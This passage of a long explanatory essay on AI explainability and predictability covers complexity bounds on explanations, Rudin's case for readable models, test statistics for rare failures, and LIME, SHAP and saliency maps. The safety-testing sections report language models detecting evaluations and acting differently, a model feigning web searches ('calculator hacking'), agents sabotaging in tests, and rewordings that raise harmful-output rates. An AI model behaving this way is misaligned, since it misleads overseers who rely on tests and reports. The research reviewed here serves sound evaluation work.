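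How fast it falls depends on the model. Suppose a model has *d* inputs between 0 and 1, and moving the inputs by some distance changes the output by at most *L* times that distance. Someone could explain the model by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing the output at the centre of each in a table. Rao shows that keeping the error to at most *δ* takes about *L*√*d*/(2*δ*) cubes along each side. With *L* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1, the table has 64 entries for a model with two inputs and about a trillion for a model with ten.

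The trillion-entry table is a worst case. A model that ignores nine of its ten inputs meets the same condition, and five entries would explain it. Rao offers a lower bound to confirm that exponential growth is unavoidable, but the bound only requires the explanation to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Rao also gives two reasons for optimism. If the data for a model with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the size of the table depends on the ten dimensions. And the output barely changes near a single applicant, so one number may describe it well enough there.

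Some functions, at the other extreme, have outputs as random as coin tosses. Rao states that for nearly all of these, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, since someone could copy 90% of the table, guess the rest and be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. But a model that predicts new cases well has learned some regularity in them, so it is not a random function.

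Rao's best-known conclusion is probably that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The proof requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex. However, the bound it uses is only the distance from one of the model's outputs to the nearest different output. That distance doesn't grow with the model's complexity, *K*(*f*), and it is zero for a model that outputs a probability, because another probability can be arbitrarily close.

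### What the proof leaves open

The basic theorem is sound, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. Suppose the lender's model follows the one-line rule except for 100 applications picked at random, which it decides the other way. Listing those exceptions takes roughly 1,500 bits, so *K*(*f*) is far higher than the complexity of the rule, yet the rule agrees with the model on 99.99% of possible applications. Conversely, a program that reverses all the model's decisions can differ in length from the model's own program by only a few bits, yet it is wrong about every application. The difference in complexity therefore reveals very little about how often an explanation fails.

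The number of exceptions doesn't show whether they matter. The 100 exceptions could be real applicants who were refused loans, or combinations of answers that no applicant would ever give.

*K*(*f*) is also hard to determine for a real model. A billion parameters of 16 bits each fill 2 GB, so *K*(*f*) is at most about 16 billion bits plus the length of a short program to run the network. It may be far lower. A network of that size trained only to add two numbers would still fill 2 GB, but a programmer could write the same function in one line. No program can calculate *K* for every function. A person can show that *K*(*f*) is low by finding a short program, but failing to find one doesn't show that *K*(*f*) is high.

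For a large language model, *K*(*f*) is almost certainly high. It can give the birthplaces of thousands of people, which no very short program could do, because the facts don't follow from one another. But someone who asks why the model gave the wrong birthplace for one person doesn't need an explanation that covers all the others.

Length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand, since a few lines of code can baffle an expert. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures "the amount of information but not the complexity to understand them". Nautilus reported that a panel of researchers at a 2016 workshop agreed that a model people can interpret has to be simple, but could not agree on whether the simplest model was the one with the fewest features, the sharpest distinctions or the smallest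 program.

### Yampolskiy's argument that some decisions are unexplainable

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that a superintelligent system would make some decisions that nobody could explain, even in principle. He requires an explanation to be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. In his example, a neural network uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all hundred with the network's weights would be useless to the applicant, and naming only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

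The formal argument treats explaining as lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. No method can shorten every file. For instance, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so the eight cannot each have a different shorter version. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the full model and its data.

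The argument shows by counting that some strings resist compression, but it doesn't show that a given decision by an AI system corresponds to one. An explanation also doesn't have to preserve everything that went into a decision. If the applicant's debts were so large that no change in the other 98 facts could have led to approval, naming the debts and the income tells the applicant what would have made a difference.

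Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system, so by this comparison some decisions would have no explanation. He concedes that translating a decision into a mathematical statement may not preserve its meaning. Another difficulty is that proving a decision was right is different from explaining why the system made it. An explanation of why the system made it always exists, even if it is only the full calculation.

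Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that its decisions would then be worse. He assumes that the best decisions come from complicated models, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes.

### Using a simple model in the first place

Rudin agrees that short explanations of complex models are inaccurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that "explanations must be wrong", because a perfectly accurate one would make the original model unnecessary. She concludes that people should use models that are readable by design, such as a short list of rules or a scoring sheet, for decisions like bail, parole and medical treatment.

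The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, illustrated this trade-off with a chart that showed deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable method. Rudin points out that a similar chart in a later DARPA document was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

Her case rests on the observation that many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four views of one murder. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the Rashomon set as all the models that perform about equally well on a dataset. The effect has a drawback, underspecification, in which copies of a model have equal test scores but different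 faults. Rudin sees the effect as an opportunity, because if there are many good models, some may be simple.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on the same data, can contain many simple models. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give nearly the same outputs, then a ball of the right size around any complex model will contain a simple one. A Rashomon set with room for four such balls that don't overlap therefore contains at least four simple models. A bigger set has room for more balls, and so contains more simple models.

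This depends on simple models being able to approximate complex ones, and on a large set of models scoring close to the best. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise, or chance in the outcomes, tends to make this set large. For example, a borrower may fail to repay because they lose their job two years later, which no application form records. When outcomes are noisy, a complex model easily learns chance patterns in the training data and then does badly on new cases. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler type of model, and a larger share of these simpler models score close to the best.

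This is consistent with Rao's theorem, which concerns copying a function that somebody has already chosen. Rudin and colleagues accept that simplicity reduces accuracy in that case, because the model's outputs contain no noise. But a lender wants to predict who will repay, and a different, simpler function may do that just as well.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

On some datasets, readable models are as accurate as complex ones. Rudin and colleagues report results for loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features per borrower. A readable model that adds up several small scores predicted defaults correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees (a combination of many decision trees) and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. Results varied by about two points between test sets, so these differences are too small to rank the three models.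 A single decision tree with seven end points was correct about 72% of the time.

Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts that requires more than 130 factors. In her work on New York's electricity grid, methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

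Rudin and her collaborators chose these examples, so a broader comparison is useful. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks with tables of data. Its comparison included the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features.

| Model | Elo rating | Average amount by which the best method's error was lower |
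|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Best single model (opaque) | 1,569 | 6.4% |

The Elo rating reflects how often one model beats another, with a standard random forest (another opaque combination of trees) fixed at 1,000. The readable model comfortably beats that forest. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that Breiman saw a trade-off partly because he counted only linear models and crude decision trees as simple, and the poor result for linear models also supports this view. Still, the ratings imply that the best opaque model would beat the explainable boosting machine about 83% of the time, though often by a modest margin. If the readable model's error were 20%, a reduction of 14.4% would bring it to about 17%.

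Opaque models have since moved further ahead. The leading methods are now neural networks that developers train in advance on large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their own network, with a rating of 1,676, placed only 11th among 99 methods. The lead of neural networks is hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 statement that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, at least if the statement is applied to tables in general.

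The claim seems more plausible for noisy medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, one of the new networks, scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost. On the MIMIC hospital records, TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and XGBoost scored 0.819. Neither model is readable, so these results don't test Rudin's argument directly, but they would be expected if chance limits how well any method can do.

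Readable models do worst when features matter mainly in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes for purely additive models. The smallest example is the task with two switches, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. A model that adds one score for each switch can't get all four settings right, because its outputs for "both off" and "both on" must have the same total as its outputs for the two mixed settings, and the correct totals are 0 and 2. A term for the pair would fix this, but when many features interact, the model soon needs too many such terms to be readable.

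Developers may also need to try several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into categories.

The model with the highest test score isn't always the best choice. Nautilus describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely go home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but in a more readable model the team found a rule that would have sent asthma patients home. These patients appeared to be at low risk because the hospital had always put them in intensive care, where they did well. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and doing so would have raised their test scores.

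### Why the argument has not carried over to images and language

Rudin's explanation is that these problems are not noisy. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so a more complex model can keep improving where a loan model would have nothing more to learn. Simple models can sometimes succeed without noise too. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset, because the digits differ so clearly from one another, but most image tasks are harder.

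The explanation seems incomplete for language. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which the preceding words rarely determine, so the outcome involves plenty of chance. But the other condition, a class of simple models that can come close to the complex ones, is missing. Nobody has found a scoring sheet or a short list of rules that can translate a letter or answer a question about it.

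The inputs are another obstacle. Rudin's original claim was about data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of past convictions. A short rule about such features makes sense to a reader, but one about a single pixel doesn't. Rudin argues that developers can make image models more readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but these models are still far from fitting on a sheet of paper. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions to their policy where there is no practical way to build a readable model.

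### When opacity is a choice

An organisation that uses an opaque model when a readable one is available has usually chosen to do so. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make this point about systems that decide on loans, jobs and public services. They accept that the trade-off between performance and explainability is well documented, but argue that the loss in performance is often small and that decision-makers control how opaque their systems are by choosing the algorithm. They therefore advise against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, since opacity can also help an organisation avoid accountability.

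Rudin and colleagues suggest testing such claims by first building opaque models to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern readable ones. A lender that has done this knows how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. Some loss may be acceptable. The insurance corporation that couldn't understand Malioutov's neural network was also offered a less accurate model made of rules, and according to Nautilus it chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business. A company that wants a chatbot has no readable alternative to a language model, so it can only decide whether to use one.

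## The difference between explaining and predicting behaviour

A company that cannot explain its language model may still be able to predict roughly what the model will do. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) distinguishes an algorithm's predictability, meaning how hard it is to say in advance what it will output, from its explainability, meaning how hard it is to account for the output afterwards.

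In 2011 IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its greatest champions. One clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both champions answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Good Morning America reported that IBM said the mistake puzzled even its own developers.

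Tutt writes that the programmers did not really know the cause, but they knew part of it. CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reports an analysis by David Ferrucci, who managed the project. Watson gave little weight to category names, because on *Jeopardy!* they only weakly suggest the expected answer. Several US towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League, both of which probably contributed. Ferrucci said that if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city", Watson would have given American cities more weight. Chicago was already its second choice, so this might have changed the answer. Ferrucci's analysis partly explains the error by identifying something that could have changed the answer, but he gave it only after the event.

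Tutt's other case is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on never braked before hitting the side of a truck turning left across its path. Tutt lists several suggested causes. The radar and camera may have missed the truck, or the software may have failed to distinguish the truck's white side from a bright sky. The software may also have mistaken the truck for an overhead sign, or detected it but been unable to stop in time.

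The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), completed after Tutt wrote, gives a simpler answer. Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking for slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to identify a truck crossing the road. The car's records contained no sign that it had detected anything, which counts against the suggestion that it detected the truck but could not stop. (The board blamed the crash mainly on the truck driver, who failed to give way, and on the car's driver, who relied too much on the automation.) So anyone who knew what the braking system was designed for could have predicted the system's failure, even without knowing exactly what the camera had registered.

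### Systems that have one property without the other

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | Points-based credit score | Simple cellular automaton |
| Unexplained | Result of a chess engine's game; effect of a drug with an unknown mechanism | Language model on an unfamiliar input |

Suppose a lender gives applicants 20 points for each year in the same job, takes off 30 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 50. Someone with four years in a job and two missed payments has 80 − 60 = 20 points. They can work out before applying that the lender will refuse, and they can see afterwards that one fewer missed payment would have reversed the decision.

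A modern chess engine beats human players almost every time, so the result of a game is easy to predict, but anyone who could foresee all the engine's moves could play as well as it does. Deep Blue's builders could at least explain why their formula rewarded certain positions. Tutt contrasts Deep Blue with Giraffe, a 2015 engine that learned to score positions in 72 hours of training, much of it spent playing against itself. Giraffe scored positions about as well as the best expert-designed engines, but nobody had specified why one position should score higher than another.

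Drugs can also have predictable effects that nobody can explain. Tutt notes that companies often begin with little more than a guess about why a drug should work, and that the mechanism sometimes remains unexplained after the drug has proved effective. Doctors can then predict roughly what share of patients will improve without knowing why. But they can predict only the effects that the trials measured. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered the drug's effect on erections.

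A cellular automaton can be easy to explain but hard to predict. It is a row of cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. In an automaton called Rule 30, each cell is 1 or 0, and its next value is *left* XOR (*centre* OR *right*), where *centre* is the cell itself and *left* and *right* are its neighbours. Starting from a single 1, the next rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The rule fits on one line, but the middle cells (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 so far) follow no obvious pattern. The usual way to find the thousandth row is to compute all the rows before it.

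The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter essay, quotes Wolfram's conclusion that even perfect information about a system may not make its behaviour easy to predict. As with Kolmogorov complexity, failing to find a shortcut for a particular system does not prove that none exists.

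Developers know every step of both the Rule 30 automaton and a neural network, but only the automaton counts as explained. A person can hold Rule 30 in mind and say which neighbour, if different, would have changed a given cell. A network's rule is billions of numbers long, too long for anyone to hold in mind.

The newsletter essay applies irreducibility to neural networks, arguing that people may never be able to explain them perfectly but that engineers will probably make them fairly predictable. Irreducibility is not much of an obstacle to predicting a single output, because a developer can usually run a copy of the network and see what it does. But developers cannot run it on every possible input, so to learn about the rest they must either generalise from a sample or find an explanation that covers them.

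It is risky to generalise from a language model's response to one request to its response to a similar one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to reword harmful requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning. When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. When a reworded version asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the chance was 19%. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this difference from the two sentences, and nobody has explained it.

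### Averages and single cases

Averages are usually much easier to predict than single cases. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly identical scores, so a developer could have predicted the score of a fifty-first to within a few tenths of a point. But the classifiers disagreed about many individual pictures, so the developer could not have used that score to predict which pictures the new classifier would get wrong.

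Developers can make a similar forecast before they train a large language model. A model's average error at predicting text tends to fall smoothly as developers add parameters and data, so they can train a series of small models and extend the curve to estimate the large model's error. That estimate is little help in predicting how the large model will answer a particular question.

An insurer can rely on averages because premiums from most customers cover the losses on a few. But where one failure could be a disaster, such as a model giving someone working instructions for a weapon, developers need to know that the failure rate is extremely low, and tests are bad at showing this.

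### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails at random with the same probability *p* on every use. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, and testers can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest value that they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

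Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is therefore 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If people use the system a billion times, a failure rate at the limit would mean a million failures. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Testers would need three billion clean trials to lower the limit to one in a billion.

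Tutt's proposal for a federal agency includes a sample standard for self-driving cars, which would require the maker to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Meeting that standard would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles an hour day and night would need ten years to drive that far, and strictly speaking the count would start again whenever the maker changed the software.

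Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. On average it would produce one harmful output a day, but a test of 3,000 queries would have a 99.7% chance of finding none.

Testing each question once may also be misleading, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

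| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Going by the single answers, a tester would have considered all four models nearly safe and found little to choose between them.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

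Researchers have developed ways to learn more from a limited number of trials. Angell and colleagues deliberately make failures more common and then correct for having done so:

1. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. They sample answers from the altered model.
3. For each harmful answer, they calculate how likely the original model was to give that same answer, compared with the altered one, and weight the answer accordingly.

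If the original model was a thousandth as likely as the modified one to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. It requires access to the model's parameters and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

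That method estimates the risk of a given query, but users will send many queries that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from untested queries in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They calculate how likely each test query is to produce a certain behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, and concentrate on the riskiest queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of the behaviour that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to fall as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor.

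For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen nothing wrong would still have good reason to worry about a release.

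Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is fairly loose, but a clean test record alone would give no forecast. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. They never forecast beyond a thousand times the number of queries they had tested, so it is uncertain whether the pattern continues to billions of queries.

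In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the predictions with real conversations after release. Over three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

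This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those cases, it correctly predicted 84% of the time whether the rate would rise or fall. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The error seems to have occurred mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough.

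Williams and colleagues could forecast how often a model will misbehave without needing to know why. But their method, like the 3/*n* formula, assumes that the tested cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will handle in use.

### When tests do not resemble use

People routinely assume that someone who handles one situation will handle similar ones. An examiner can pass a learner driver after less than an hour because someone who copes with junctions in one town will usually cope with them in the next. Tutt points out that people evolved to understand one another and have no such natural advantage with algorithms. A tester therefore has less reason to assume that a network that handles one set of cases will handle others that a person would consider similar.

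New conditions can make a good record irrelevant. Williams and colleagues mention new tools, world events and seasonal changes in what people ask. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on abilities the earlier model lacked. Attackers are also a problem, because they search for inputs that make a model fail, and a random sample will contain few of those.

Language models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. Needham and colleagues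 (2025), as summarised in *EvalDetectBench*, had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these scores measure what models can detect when prompted, and the models may detect less when they aren't asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models and found that in each one it differed between test prompts and real ones. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects what they do.

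When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, were much harder to tell from real use.

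Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning raised that possibility. However, the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards, which would make a model more careful anyway. In one episode, a model wrote that the right behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse, and then poured the liquid as instructed.

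A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated might also behave worse than it would in reality, since its actions would have no consequences. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, describes both possibilities. In a majority of their runs, most of the models it investigated considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which sabotage fell to near zero when the researchers made the surroundings more realistic and nudged the agents less. Less nudging would probably have reduced sabotage anyway, so realism may account for only part of the fall.

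Test results can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and more trials of the same kind won't correct them. Three million trials without a failure would be little evidence of how a model behaves in real use if it behaved differently whenever it detected a trial. Volkswagen's engine software defeated emissions tests in this way, but its engineers had designed it to do so.

### What an explanation would add

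An explanation can give people reason to expect certain behaviour from a system in untested cases. The competing explanations of the Tesla crash, for example, lead to different predictions. If the car failed to brake because the truck was white against a bright sky, it should brake for a dark truck on a dull day. If it failed because Tesla had built the braking system only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, it will probably fail to brake for crossing vehicles of any colour in any weather.

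The NTSB describes track tests by the US road safety regulator in which the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes. But neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles that crossed its path or turned across it. Someone who had seen only the rear-end results, however many, would have had no reason to expect this. The one-sentence explanation about the same lane leaves out nearly everything about how the software works, but it correctly identifies a whole class of failures.

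Knowing how a drug works is useful in the same way. Viagra slows the breakdown of a chemical that relaxes blood vessels, and nitrates, which doctors prescribe for chest pain, make the body produce more of the same chemical. A doctor who knows both facts can expect a dangerous drop in blood pressure if a patient takes the drugs together. Separate trials of each drug, however large, would not reveal this interaction.

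A system still needs testing after someone has explained it. A wrong explanation can fit every test so far, as the mistaken explanation of Network A did, and may make people too confident about new cases. Even with a correct explanation, predicting behaviour may take a lot of computing, as with Rule 30. But an explanation helps testers choose which tests to run. A tester who suspected that Network A adds its inputs would think of trying the half settings.

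Explanations can also show where people should stop using a system. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict driving automation to the conditions for which they designed it. Tesla intended Autopilot for limited-access roads, and the car could identify the type of road it was on, but the driver could still use the system on a highway with cross traffic. Language model developers would find it much harder to set such a limit, because training determines which inputs a model handles well, and no design document lists them.

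## Explaining single decisions from outside the model

Developers who cannot explain a trained model from its parameters can instead vary its inputs, see how the output changes, and summarise the pattern in readable form. The result is a post hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training for a model not designed to be readable. Many of these methods require only permission to run the model, so customers and inspectors can use them too.

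### Fitting a simple model around one decision

A function that is complicated overall may be nearly straight close to one input. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a program that sorted internet posts into Christian and atheist ones. To explain the label on one post:

1. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
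2. It runs the classifier on every copy *z* and records the output *f*(*z*).
3. It gives each copy a weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a simple scoring rule *g*, which adds up points for a handful of words, by minimising Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The words with the most points, positive or negative, are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

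A classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism labelled 94% of test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared almost only in the atheism training examples. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right just 57% of the time.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that LIME cannot explain everything. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's function bends sharply even close to the input, no simple sum of points will fit it.

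LIME's explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In the task with two switches, the output is 1 when exactly one is on. Suppose both are on. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives each switch a weight of −1, which correctly suggests that turning either one off would raise the output. With a very wide neighbourhood, it gives both switches a weight of 0. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, so a second run may differ somewhat.

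### Dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output at some baseline, such as an average applicant. In principle, the calculation goes like this:

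1. Set every input to its baseline value.
2. Change the inputs to the applicant's real values one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the movements for each input.

The formula for the Shapley value of input *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*. There are *d* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the others have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

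Shapley values work well for a points-based credit score. Suppose the score adds 20 points for each year in a job and subtracts 30 for each missed payment. The applicant with four years and two missed payments scored 20. If the average applicant has six years and one missed payment, the baseline score is 90. The Shapley values are 20 × (4 − 6) = −40 for the job and −30 × (2 − 1) = −30 for the missed payments, which together account for the whole gap of 70 points.

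The two switches are harder. Suppose both are on and the baseline is both off. Turning on switch 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, but turning it on second lowers the output from 1 to 0:

*φ*₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

By symmetry, switch 2 also gets 0. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), with only switch 2 on, then switch 2 already has its real value, so it changes nothing and gets 0. Turning on switch 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0 in either order, so switch 1 gets −1.

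| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Switch 1 | Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over all four settings | ½ | −¼ | −¼ |

Every row is correct, and its values add up to the output (0) minus the output at the baseline. But someone who saw only the top row would probably conclude that neither switch matters, even though flipping either one would change the output.

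Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the values and a baseline add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP over LIME, which lacks at least one of these properties under its usual settings. But the values are unique only once someone has chosen what to substitute for a "missing" input.

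*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing replacement values for inputs, including fixed values, random draws from the data, and draws from similar cases. Random draws can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Draws from similar cases avoid this, but they can assign high importance to an input that the model ignores because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

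Calculating the values exactly is slow because 20 inputs form about a million groups. Programs such as Kernel SHAP therefore sample some of the groups and estimate the values with a weighted fit much like LIME's.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually a picture, that seem to have mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient. If *S* is the network's score for "bird", the program calculates ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ* for each pixel *xᵢ*, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours each pixel according to that value. The program needs access to the network's parameters, but nobody has to interpret them.

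Gradients can reveal differences between networks that Shapley values do not. Network A works by adding the switches and Network B by subtracting them, but both give the same outputs at all four on-off settings, so their Shapley values are identical when those settings are used as baselines. If the switches are replaced with dimmers set to 0.5 and 0.4, the gradients are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B.

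A gradient describes only tiny changes, and maps made from gradients tend to look speckled, so researchers have developed many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x̄*, often a black image:

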